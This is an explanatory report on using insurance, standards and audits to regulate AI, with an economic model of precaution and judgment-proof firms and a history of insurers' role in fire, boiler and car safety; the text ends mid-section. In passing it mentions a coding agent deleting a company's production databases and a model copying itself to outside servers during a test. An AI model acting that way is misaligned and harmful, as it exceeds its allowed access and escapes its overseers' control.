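# Insurance and private standards alongside government regulation of AI, and the risk of acting too late

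## What private regulation is, and why timing matters

Private regulation, or private governance, consists of rules that non-state bodies such as insurers, standards organisations and auditors write and enforce. These rules sometimes have the backing of a statute, but often only that of a contract. Fire and car insurers ran such regimes long before anyone proposed them for artificial intelligence (AI). Several companies now sell a version for AI, and part of its appeal is speed, since the US Congress has so far written few rules for the technology.

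In a typical transaction, a software company wants to sell a bank an AI voice agent to answer customers' calls. An AI agent is a system that makes decisions and takes actions without a person overseeing each one. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the think tank CSIS, points out that the United States has no federal framework for judging such a deployment. No official can therefore tell the bank whether the agent is safe enough, so the bank's purchasing department asks the seller for a certificate from an outside tester and proof of insurance.

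ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, obtained both in February 2026. According to a press release from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), ElevenLabs' agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and mishaps, which the testers modelled on real failures. Insurers then offered to cover losses such as those caused when an agent gives a customer wrong information. AIUC developed the standard behind the certificate and earns its money from AI insurance and certification, so it has a financial interest in claiming that the tests proved the product robust. A bank can also learn little from the number of tests unless it knows how many the agents failed.

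It is hard to establish how common such demands are. CSIS calls it utterly routine for business customers to refuse suppliers who cannot prove that they carry the relevant insurance, and that practice is much older than AI. Evidence that customers now ask for AI cover in particular comes largely from people who sell it. *AI Insurance* (2026), from the specialist insurer Armilla, describes purchasing departments that want proof of cover and contracts that oblige the seller to pay for harmful outputs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, likewise lists companies under pressure from their customers among the natural candidates for AIUC's certificate. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the insurance industry consider AIUC's warnings about unpriced AI risk overblown and part of a sales campaign.

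### The four parts of a private regime

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount, the airline had to honour it, which CSIS says cost 812 Canadian dollars. Companies can also shift liability by contract. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the amount that customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers offer comparable terms, with an exception for intellectual-property claims. A firm that builds a product on one of these developers' models therefore carries most of the remaining risk, and its own customers will want to know whether it can pay.

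Insurance transfers that risk, for a fee, to a company that holds capital against losses. Older policies fit AI agents badly. In April 2026 a coding agent with valid credentials deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) explains that cyber insurance is worded for losses caused by an intruder, so it may not pay for a loss like this one. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) mentions a commercial property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee and had to take out a special policy instead.

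A standard is a written set of requirements for checking a company or product. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, combines material from the US government's voluntary AI risk framework, the European Union's AI Act and a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and adds safeguards specific to agents, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* An audit is a check against a standard by an outside party. Armilla does some auditing before it sells a policy. It tests the client's models for weaknesses and compares the client's risk management with international standards, according to Newsmax, and it declines to insure anything to do with medical diagnosis or mental health.

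None of the four works well alone. If courts never made a company pay for what its agent did, the company would have no liability to insure, and an insurer would have no reason to examine the agent. A company that is liable but uninsured may learn what its carelessness costs only after an accident, when it may have no money left. An auditor without a standard can offer only an opinion. An insurer without an audit has to take the applicant's word, and most of the industry is in roughly that position. The Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body at the London insurance market, surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025. CSIS reports that the association concluded that insurers are remote from their clients' use of AI and collect little data on it.

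Where the parts connect, each gives the next some force. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that sellers need insurance to win large contracts, and must install the safeguards insurers demand to get it. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC and Trout works there, so they have a stake in the argument. The mechanism is still plausible, and something similar has happened in cyber insurance. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes how cyber insurers came to agree on requiring controls such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* suggests that the equivalent conditions for AI agents might be limits on what an agent may do, human approval above some threshold, monitoring, and a record of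 the agent's actions.

### The vocabulary of insurance

A driver whose car has airbags and anti-lock brakes may pay a lower premium (the price of an insurance policy). Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Goldman that an AI agent that passes the AIUC-1 audit could similarly earn its seller better terms.

The coverage limit is the most an insurer will pay, and the policyholder bears any loss above it. Policies that cover AI often set a second, lower limit for AI claims. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a policy with $5 million in cyber cover that pays at most $500,000 on an AI claim.

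Moral hazard is the reduced incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. For example, a cyclist with theft insurance might stop using a heavy lock. Every insurer faces this problem, and the main dispute about insurance as a form of regulation is whether insurers' inspections and prices outweigh it.

A person or company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. For example, if a teenager with no savings or insurance wrecks a neighbour's car, the neighbour can win in court and still collect nothing, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the teenager little reason to drive carefully. Large companies can also be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough. Trout argues that a sufficiently bad catastrophe would bankrupt even the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and leave victims or taxpayers to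 bear the losses.

Tail risk is the risk of a very unlikely event that causes extreme losses. House fires are an example, since most households never lose their home to one, but the few that do lose nearly everything in it. According to research that Trout cites, people and young organisations tend to neglect such risks. With AI, these extreme events are also the ones in which the developer is most likely to be judgment-proof and the insurer's coverage limit is most likely to fall short.

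### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that while a technology is young, societies can steer it but tend to know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harm, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

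Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed the design of cars or how drivers used them, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the depletion of non-renewable resources. Today the effects are plain, but change is hard because other things have developed around the car, and changing one means changing many more. Collingridge called the 1908 situation the prediction horn of the dilemma and the present one the control horn.

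Many people who cite the dilemma stop there, which makes the problem seem hopeless. Genus and Stirling complain that the literature cites Collingridge constantly but engages little with his work, which included remedies. Since error is certain, he advised making decisions whose mistakes will show up quickly and be easy to undo, a property he called corrigibility. He also advised keeping several technical options available so that nothing depends on one of them.

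Croy raises a good objection to this advice. Corrigibility costs money, and a developer who can predict nothing cannot know how much of it to buy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could work out how much to spend on monitoring it. Croy answers that ignorance is not total. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the consequences of the electric car than anyone in 1908 could say about the car, and most technologies fall somewhere between being too new to predict and being too entrenched to change. Insurers need that middle ground too, because they cannot price a harm that nobody has imagined and have little leverage over a practice on which all their clients already depend.

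Experience since 1980 suggests that the tension between knowledge and control is real but less disabling than the starkest statements of the dilemma imply. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, reaches this conclusion. Many new machines cause harm in familiar ways, so regulators can understand the gases a novel engine emits without understanding the engine itself. Nuclear power and civil aviation can fail in more obscure ways, but competent organisations run them from a limited number of facilities, with several layers of protection against any single fault, and their safety record is better than people in the 1970s expected.

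General-purpose AI fits one of the article's difficult cases well: "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". Frontier developers, like reactor operators, may be few enough for a regulator or an insurer to find them all, but the thousands of firms that deploy their models are not. The article also explains that industrial countries could put millions of dirty cars on the road and clean them up afterwards because the damage built up gradually and the environment could recover. Acting later does not help with a sudden, irreversible loss.

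### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the narrower complaint that law changes more slowly than technology. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, attributed the problem both to science speeding up and to legal and ethical oversight slowing down. *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) quotes the writer Larry Downes: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies the idea to AI and observes that many risks of generative systems became apparent only after companies had deployed the systems widely.

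Slowness and ignorance are separate problems, though writers often conflate them. In 1908, a parliament able to pass a statute in a week would still not have known what to put in it, and one with perfect foresight might still have needed years to agree. Private insurers can respond faster by rewriting their terms whenever a policy comes up for renewal, but they still need to know what the risks are. An insurer with no record of past losses may know as little as the legislature does.

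Some authors doubt that slow lawmaking is much of a problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) accepts that legislating for a new technology is sometimes sensible, but argues that people more often want to do it without enough justification. *Three short responses* attributes part of the worry about slow law to technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course whatever people decide. This criticism has some merit, because developers, investors and customers choose how fast to build and deploy AI, and insurers can influence that choice. But the pace they choose can still be too fast for legislatures to keep up with.

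### What is in dispute

The claim that private regimes can act sooner and adapt faster than governments needs testing. Trout and colleagues expect public rules either to be too broad or to go out of date quickly, and expect markets to adjust faster. Kvist told Goldman that top-down regulation is "hard to get right", and that leaving matters to the AI companies does not work either, because they are already retreating from voluntary safety commitments. CSIS makes a similar case from cybersecurity. American legislators debated the subject from the mid-1990s into the 2020s and passed narrow statutes, while cyber insurers' demands shaped what companies did.

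The same CSIS paper, however, estimates that the cyber insurance market took roughly twenty years to mature, and that insurers never gained a proper way to verify what their clients did. Insurers can refuse a risk much more quickly than they can learn to manage it. CSIS cites an April 2026 news report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. An exclusion may discourage a company from using AI, but it doesn't give the company a safer way to use it.

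The other claim is that there may be too little time left to build either kind of regime. If AI systems improve every month while statutes, standards and insurance markets take years to develop, they may all arrive only after the technology is entrenched or a disaster has happened. Anyone who believes this and also relies on insurance has to explain why AI insurance would mature much faster than cyber insurance did.

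Advocates of insurance, several of whom work for AIUC, argue that insurers with their own money at stake will measure and reduce risks that AI developers neglect. Advocates of licensed verifiers want governments to license private bodies to assess AI developers or their systems. CSIS recommends this because it would give insurers information they now lack. Sceptics of regulation by insurance, such as Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, both quoted by Trout, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes companies safer. Trout himself concedes that the market will not do this without help from public policy. Supporters of direct public regulation want legislatures and agencies to set and enforce the rules, because insurers are not accountable to voters and need not consider any interest beyond their own losses. CSIS accepts this as a legitimate concern.

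## How an insurer can make a company safer, or less safe

Once a company has paid its premium, its insurer gains from every accident the company avoids. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) conclude in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers can take over some of the work of safety regulators, and sometimes do it better. But insurance makes the company safer only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard, the company's tendency to take less care because it is insured.

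Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tries to work out when insurers make companies safer. Trout works for AIUC, an AI insurance company that would benefit if policymakers relied on insurers. He states that the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research and that AIUC did not fund it. He says elsewhere that he finished the work before joining the company.

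Insurers can have a commercial reason to want fewer accidents, even though accidents are the reason people buy insurance. In a condensed version of their article published by the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that an insurer can require a cheap precaution, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its rivals. Trout adds that volatile losses force an insurer to hold more capital in reserve, so steadier losses let it sell more cover.

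### The insurer's tools

Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, sort insurers' regulatory activities into seven categories, including underwriting, pricing and claims management. Underwriting, the assessment of an applicant, comes first and often involves a long questionnaire and sometimes a visit. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to check how a landfill was built and how its operator disposes of waste. The insurer needs to know the applicant's current practices and how often similar companies have had losses. Assessment fails when applicants hide something or do not know it themselves, and checking every answer is expensive. Most consumers, unlike manufacturers, cannot produce the information, and Trout cites research that gives this as one reason why insurers make little effort to regulate them.

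An insurer can encourage precautions by charging less to clients who take them. In Ben-Shahar and Logue's comparison, a regulator has to decide whether every building needs sprinklers, whereas an insurer can offer a discount and let each owner compare it with the cost of installing them. To set the discount, the insurer must know how much sprinklers reduce expected losses and be able to tell whether the owner has installed them. Without that knowledge, it may have to base the premium on the client's size and industry alone. Such a premium still rises when a company does more of something risky, as Trout points out, but it does not reward the company for taking more care. Insurers can also raise the premium after a claim, which works for car crashes but hardly works for a disaster that no client has had yet.

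A deductible is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays itself. The insurer needs little information to use one, because it only has to measure the loss. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz object that a deductible is simply the absence of insurance for part of the loss. Trout grants that they have a point, but replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour out of proportion to its size. His evidence includes a well-known experiment on health insurance, but patients deciding whether to see a doctor may be a poor guide to how companies behave when facing a catastrophe.

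An insurer can go further and make specific precautions a condition of cover, or refuse to insure the company at all. It then needs to know which precautions work and how to check that the company is taking them. If it checks only paperwork, the company can meet the condition without becoming safer. Good conditions can help a company whose only legal guidance is a duty to take reasonable care. Ben-Shahar and Logue credit insurers with turning such vague duties into concrete rules and demanding stricter precautions than many public building codes do.

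Trout doubts that liability insurers will often require much more care than the law does. Where a company is liable only for negligence, its insurer owes nothing for accidents that happen despite legally adequate care, so it gains little from preventing them. A fire insurer, by contrast, pays for a burnt house even if the house met the building code, so it has a reason to ask for more than the code requires.

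Some insurers monitor their clients after issuing a policy. Car insurers offer devices that record how a customer drives, and nuclear insurers inspect power plants. Monitoring requires expert staff and continuing access to the client's operations, so it is seldom worth the expense for a small client. A frontier AI developer would be a large client, but its engineers may know far more about a new model than the insurer does. Trout treats this gap as a serious problem, though he notes that testers can try to break a running AI system far more cheaply than they could stress-test a nuclear reactor.

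After an accident, the insurer investigates and may refuse to pay, for instance because the client lied in its application. The insurer therefore has to check the applications only of clients who make a claim, and the risk of refusal gives the others a reason to be honest. Ben-Shahar and Logue acknowledge that an insurer could abuse this power by asking deliberately vague questions, and they rely on the courts to punish bad faith. With liability insurance, a refusal can also hurt the victim, because the policy may be the only source of compensation if the company can't pay the damages itself.

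Liability insurers usually also pay for the client's legal defence, and they may save more by spending on lawyers than on safeguards. Research that Trout cites found that insurers coached employers mainly on avoiding discrimination lawsuits and less on making the workplace healthy. Trout also reports that after some computer break-ins, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This lowers the insurer's expected payout but increases the danger to other people, because the client never learns what went wrong.

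Insurers also pay for safety research, such as the crash tests that car insurers fund. They need engineering knowledge for this, because they can learn from past claims what broke but may not learn how to prevent it. Rival insurers also benefit from the results without sharing the cost. Car insurers managed to cooperate, but Trout calls that the exception. He also does not expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to their clients' existing products.

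Finally, an insurer can lobby for stricter rules, as car insurers did for compulsory airbags, but it must know which rule would reduce claims. In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Avraham and Porat (2023) suspect that insurers may want the opposite, because people buy more insurance when the world is more dangerous. They argue that insurers have an incentive to act together to keep risks high, including through lobbying. Trout notes that other scholars dispute this and that most of what insurers do is meant to reduce risk. Both motives could exist in one company, since an insurer gains when its existing customers have fewer accidents, but also when fear leads other people to buy insurance.

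### What a company stands to lose

Economists who study accident law use a simple formula for how much care a company will take. Let x be the amount the company spends on precautions, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and L the harm the accident would do. The best choice for society is the x that minimises x + p(x) × L, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. But a company cannot pay out more than its assets, A, so it minimises

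x + p(x) × min(L, A)

where min(L, A) means the smaller of the harm and the assets. The formula assumes that the courts hold the company liable for every accident it causes and that the company cares only about expected costs. If the assets are smaller than the harm, the company chooses its precautions as though the accident would do no more damage than it can pay for.

In an invented example, an accident would do $100 billion of harm, and the company has $20 billion in assets. A precaution costing $500 million a year would cut the yearly probability of the accident from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. Expected harm would fall by 0.6 percent of $100 billion, or $600 million a year, so the precaution is worth more to society than it costs. The uninsured company would save only 0.6 percent of $20 billion, or $120 million a year, so it would decline the precaution.

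Whether insurance changes this decision depends on how much the policy covers and whether the insurer charges less when the company takes more care. The figures in the table are based on a premium equal to what the insurer expects to pay out.

| Arrangement | Company's yearly saving from the precaution | Is it worth $500 million to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $120 million | No |
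| Full cover, flat premium | Nothing | No |
| Full cover, premium that tracks care | $600 million | Yes |
| $20 billion of cover, premium that tracks care, company's own $20 billion exposed above the policy | $240 million | No |
| About $63 billion of cover on the same terms | $500 million | Break-even |

With full cover and a premium that tracks care, the company pays $1 billion a year without the precaution and $400 million with it, so it takes the precaution. A flat premium leaves the decision the same as it would be without insurance, but it weakens the company's incentive to reduce risk, a problem known as moral hazard. If the same reduction in risk cost only $100 million, an uninsured company would pay for it to save $120 million, while a company with full cover at a flat price would not. A $1 billion deductible would restore only $6 million of the lost incentive.

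If the company can still lose its own $20 billion after the policy is exhausted, an accident costs the insurer and the company a combined total of the cover plus $20 billion. The precaution saves an expected 0.6 percent of that total each year. The saving reaches $500 million only if the total is about $83 billion, which requires about $63 billion of cover. Trout puts the most that commercial insurers could provide to a single company at roughly $20 billion. With that much cover, the company would still decline the precaution. The insurer would have little reason to insist on it, because its expected payout would fall by only $120 million a year. If it made the precaution a condition of cover, a rival could drop the condition, charge $120 million more, and take the client.

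The company also wouldn't choose to buy full cover. Even with the precaution in place, it would pay $900 million a year for safety and insurance together, while its expected loss from doing nothing would be $200 million. Trout therefore argues that companies already shielded by their limited assets will insure only if the law requires it.

The economist T. Randolph Beard noticed that a company at risk of bankruptcy pays for safety partly with money that its victims would otherwise collect, which makes safety cheaper for the company. The formula leaves out this discount, which is worth about $2 million a year in this example because the accident is so unlikely. The formula also ignores future profits, which the owners lose if the company fails. According to a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that Trout discusses, a company may therefore take more care than is efficient if an accident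 is the main threat to its survival, but may spend even less on safety than the simple formula predicts if the main threat is weak sales.

### Trout's model

Limited assets are only one reason a company may take too little care, and Trout's model covers such reasons more generally. He starts from an ideal world in which everyone is rational and fully informed, and the courts work perfectly. Companies there spend on safety until another dollar would prevent exactly a dollar of harm. Real companies depart from this level because of what he calls background distortions, which usually leave care too low. Insurance then adds moral hazard, which lowers care further, and a higher coverage limit makes the potential drop larger. The insurer's tools raise care again. If care ends up closer to the ideal than it was before the company bought insurance, Trout calls the difference a net regulatory effect.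 If moral hazard outweighs the effect of these tools, he calls the result a net hazard effect.

The invented example fits this pattern. The ideal incentive to install the precaution was $600 million, but the company's limited assets reduced it to $120 million. Full insurance at a flat price reduced it to zero, while a premium that varied with the company's level of care restored it to $600 million.

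In the model, insurers cannot improve a company's level of care if it is already right. They can improve it only when the company's incentives are poor and their own are better. Trout does not estimate how distorted any of these incentives are, so the model can show where insurers might help but not by how much.

### Why frontier developers may take too little care

Trout expected judgment-proofness to be the main problem among frontier developers, as he had argued in earlier papers. He tested this by asking whether each company could survive a $20 billion claim. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might, if investors were willing to put in more money after a disaster. These assessments use finances from mid-2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic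 have both grown a great deal since.

Trout concluded that other distortions matter more. But he chose $20 billion for his test because that is about what insurers could cover, and a catastrophe could do much more harm. A company that can survive a $20 billion claim may still be judgment-proof against a $100 billion one. His test shows that insurers could do little about this distortion in the largest companies, but it doesn't show that the distortion is small.

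Competition is one of the distortions he considers more important. It rewards a developer for stopping its chatbot from inventing facts, because that will gain it customers. It gives much less reward for preventing a model from copying itself to outside servers during a test and committing crimes there, because customers don't notice when this is prevented. Startups that are quickly spending their investors' money also have more reason to fear falling behind than to fear a rare accident.

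As evidence of neglect, Trout cites news reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. He also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. The reports are more direct evidence of what companies do, since researchers could hold that opinion whether or not companies were spending the efficient amount.

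A company that pays for safety research bears the whole cost, while its competitors can often copy the result. An insurer that covered most of the industry would have more reason to fund the research, because it would get more of the benefit through fewer claims from all its clients.

Developers also share a reputation. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong. If one AI developer caused a comparable accident, its rivals would suffer too. Each therefore benefits when the others are careful, but has an incentive to save money on its own precautions. Even if every developer has good intentions, when many decide independently whether a powerful system is safe to release, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to release it first.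 Trout thinks this is even more likely in an industry full of young companies whose founders tend to be overconfident.

Developers may also count on a government rescue. If politicians regard AI as essential to the economy or national security, they may bail out a developer after a disaster, or pay for the emergency response and never recover the money. Trout acknowledges that this is in tension with his argument about reputation, because a company that expects a bailout has less reason to worry about a public backlash. Whether a bailout or a backlash is more likely probably depends on the accident and on who is in power.

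He thinks insurers have the most room to improve safety where a very large accident, which he defines as one costing more than $100 million, harms people who are not the developer's customers. Unlike customers, these people cannot respond to a bad product by leaving, so they can only sue. He finds little sign of a market failure when AI products go wrong in everyday ways. AIUC and its competitors currently insure those everyday problems, so this finding does not favor his employer's business. Insurance also cannot help with harm that a policyholder causes on purpose, because no insurer will cover it.

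### Conditions for success

When a policyholder has poor incentives to be safe, an insurer may be able to improve its safety. According to Trout, whether this happens depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the market.

Large companies are easier to regulate than consumers because one inspection can affect a great deal of risk. This is true of frontier AI developers, and there are few of them to inspect. But confident founders are the people least likely to buy enough insurance, and an insurer will find it expensive to change the behaviour of a client who enjoys taking risks.

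The type of risk matters partly because of the law, since insurers cannot price liability with confidence if they do not know when courts will impose it. If a company has to pay regardless of fault, there is also less room for legal manoeuvres, so an insurer that wants to reduce its payouts has to reduce accidents. Very large policies also help, because an insurer that could lose billions in a single event has to investigate beforehand, while one facing a stream of small claims can learn from them as they arrive. Insurers can often price a known danger even if they understand it poorly, but they have much more trouble with one that nobody has thought of.

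Trout favours specialist insurers and, above all, mutual insurers, which belong to the companies they insure. The members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to police one another, and no single member controls the board. A captive insurer lacks that independence because it belongs to the one company it covers.

It is harder to say how much insurers should compete. Competition sometimes makes them work harder to reduce losses, but it can also lead them to underprice risks to win business, and it discourages research that rivals could use. For catastrophic AI risks, Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer covering the few major developers, but he does not expect one to form without government intervention.

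### The scholarly dispute

Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but they disagree about how often it does more than offset the moral hazard it creates. Abraham and Schwarcz think much of what insurers do to control their clients only offsets this moral hazard. Ben-Shahar and Logue see insurers as regulators who supply incentives and expertise that companies would otherwise lack.

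Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers know more about risk than public agencies do, and that insurers, which compete with one another, lose money when they misjudge a risk, while agencies do not. That argument is convincing for car crashes, which produce plenty of data, but weaker for a new AI system with no record of accidents, unless testing can provide the missing data. Insurers also lose money only up to the coverage limit. In the example above, an insurer with a $20 billion policy would pay for a fifth of the harm and have no financial stake in the rest.

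Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument from competition depends on customers choosing insurers that lower premiums by lowering risk. But an insurer can also attract customers by asking fewer questions or by charging too little for a danger that may not materialise for years. Trout shares much of their optimism about insurers, but his preference for a single insurer amounts to conceding that competition would not produce the right result for catastrophes. Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument also depends on legal liability matching the actual harm, since an insurer has no financial reason to prevent damage its client will never have to pay for. They acknowledge that "the profit motive is not a panacea" and that insurers' incentives sometimes diverge from society's.

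Abraham and Schwarcz's argument requires at least one of these links to fail often. Trout reports that they point to insurers that do not control moral hazard or coordinate with one another, that underprice to gain market share, and that help clients avoid liability by hiding information. Such failures are enough to refute the idea that insurance reliably works as regulation. To show that insurance usually makes companies less safe, Abraham and Schwarcz would also have to assume that the companies' incentives were reasonably good before they bought insurance.

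That assumption is least plausible for judgment-proof companies. In the example, the company had only $120 million to lose, so insurance at a flat price could remove at most that much of its incentive to be careful, while a premium that tracked care could add $480 million. Trout cites Abraham and Schwarcz's own article to support the view that compulsory insurance can help in such cases. The disagreement is then mainly about whether an insurer can observe how careful its client is, and whether it can charge a careless client more without losing it to a rival.

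There is little evidence on how often insurers make companies safer. Trout cites one study of environmental liability in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes, and another that found strong moral hazard among insured drivers. He thinks few studies are powerful enough to establish what policyholders would have done without insurance.

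## What insurance did for safety in earlier industries

Advocates of AI insurance base much of their case on history. Trout and colleagues, two of whom founded AIUC, credit insurers with ending Philadelphia's fire crisis in the 1700s, making electrical goods safer and helping to cut deaths per mile on American roads by 90 percent. Insurers did work on all three problems, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement they caused, because the same decades brought new laws, better engineering and better public services. The best evidence comes from leaking fuel tanks in the American Midwest, where one state switched to private insurance and its neighbours did not.

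### Fire

In 1752 Benjamin Franklin and other leading Philadelphians founded the Philadelphia Contributionship, a mutual insurer whose members covered one another's fire losses. One of two master builders inspected each house before the company accepted it. According to The Philadelphia Contributionship's *Surveying the Present*, a history of these inspections, the builders recorded the thickness of the party walls and whether the roof had a trap door and railings, which helped people fight a fire from above. Brick houses with nine-inch party walls and a railed roof got the best rates, and wooden houses paid the most. From 1768 the company would not order a survey of a house outside the city until the owner had fitted the rails and the trap door.

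Trout and colleagues write that Franklin "solved Philadelphia's fire crisis" with market incentives rather than regulation. The dates in The Philadelphia Contributionship's *Timeline* do not fit that claim well. The company insured wooden buildings for its first seventeen years and stopped in 1769. In 1795 it joined other insurers in petitioning the city to ban wooden buildings from crowded districts, which suggests that refusing to insure them had not been enough. A fire in 1839 destroyed 52 buildings, and one in 1850 destroyed 354.

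The insurer's refusal to cover wooden houses probably encouraged people to build in brick, as the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Contributionship* maintains. But the essay also credits the city's more reliable water supply and better fire equipment for the company's growing assets in the early nineteenth century. Nobody can separate these influences, because there is no similar city without an insurer to compare Philadelphia with.

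The company also stopped insuring houses with trees in front, since trees could feed a fire and get in the way of the equipment. In 1784, some policyholders who liked their trees set up a rival insurer that insured such houses. The Contributionship dropped its ban in 1810. Without knowing how many houses burned because of trees, it is hard to say whether competition corrected an overly cautious rule or weakened a sensible one.

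Competition had a clearer benefit for New England's mills. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, who owned a woollen mill in Providence, asked his insurer to take into account the fire doors and other protections he had installed. The insurer refused, according to Hagley's *Here's a Vault post for all the savvy shoppers out there*, so Allen founded a company with other mill owners who had taken similar precautions. *The Prevention of Loss by Fire*, an early account of these "factory mutuals", reports that they set their rates at three-quarters of what ordinary insurers charged for the same property. After 1850 they did not need to ask their members for extra money to cover losses. At first they would not insure the picker rooms, where machines opened and cleaned the raw fibre, because these rooms caught fire too easily.

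The mutuals' executives inspected the mills themselves, and later the companies hired engineers to do it. According to *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*, the mutuals opened a laboratory to test sprinklers and other devices in 1886, half a century after Allen's quarrel with his insurer. The mutuals' low rates are good evidence that members' mills had fewer or smaller fires than other mills, but weaker evidence that the mutuals made the mills safer, because the founders were already the most careful owners in the business.

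### Electrical goods and steam boilers

Electric lighting created a new fire hazard. Insurers lost money when faulty wiring or appliances started a fire, so they wanted a laboratory that would test products and reject bad ones. In 1894 the engineer William Henry Merrill used insurers' money to open one in Chicago, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Manufacturers could use a UL label to advertise that their products had passed.

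By about 1916 UL earned enough from manufacturers' fees to do without the insurers' subsidy. Since then its income has come largely from the companies whose products it judges, a conflict of interest that today's AI verifiers also face. This conflict is limited because manufacturers have little reason to pay for a label that insurers, shops and building inspectors no longer trust. UL's survival shows that insurers can create a lasting testing body, but it is hard to tell how many fires the testing prevented, since local governments were also writing electrical codes into law.

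Steam boilers are an older example. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold insurance and inspection together. The company paid if a boiler exploded, so it saved money whenever an inspector found a corroded plate or a stuck safety valve in time. Boilers suit this arrangement well because most of the warning signs are physical and an inspector can check for them every year.

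Hartford's inspectors had no power over owners who did not buy its policies. In 1905, almost forty years after the company opened, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state then wrote rules for building and inspecting boilers. About a decade after the accident, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code, which states and cities made compulsory. Explosions became much rarer during the twentieth century. Insurers' inspections very likely helped, but compulsory codes and better steel arrived in the same period.

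### Cars and workplaces

American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. Insurers pay for crashes, so they have an interest in safer cars. Trout and colleagues say that the institute's crashworthiness ratings and lobbying for airbags contributed to the 90 percent drop in deaths per mile over the twentieth century.

Most of that drop came too early for the institute to have caused it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put the death rate at 18 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1925 and 1.7 in 1997, a drop of about 90 percent. The rate had already fallen to about 5 by 1960, when the institute was a year old. The rest of the decline coincided with federal vehicle safety standards, which Congress authorised in 1966, and with seat-belt laws, better roads and campaigns against drunk driving. The institute did not begin its well-known crash-test ratings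 until 1995.

Insurers have a stronger claim to some of the credit for airbags. In 1981 the federal government cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. State Farm, a large car insurer, challenged the decision in court, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified it. Airbags became compulsory in all new cars in the late 1990s. In this case insurers improved safety by pressing the government to regulate, which took most of two decades.

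Trout makes a similar claim about factories. In the 1910s American law clearly assigned liability for workplace injuries to employers, and insurers sent engineers to look for ways to prevent claims. Trout credits these engineers with improvements that halved injury rates between 1926 and 1945. But those figures start more than a decade after the change in the law, so they cannot show whether injuries were already falling before insurers became involved. Even if he is right, the law deserves part of the credit, because it created the liability that insurers covered.

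### Leaking fuel tanks

Underground fuel tanks corrode, and the leaking petrol can contaminate drinking water. In 1988 US federal regulators began requiring tank owners to show that they could pay for a clean-up, with at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Many petrol stations are small businesses, and a serious leak could cost more than the station would ever earn, so without cover they would have been unable to pay the damages a court awarded.

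Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to provide this cover. Most of the money came from a petrol tax of roughly one cent a gallon. Tank owners typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, whatever its age or condition. By the mid-1990s, claims had made the funds in Michigan and Illinois insolvent. Illinois raised its petrol tax and kept its fund open, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

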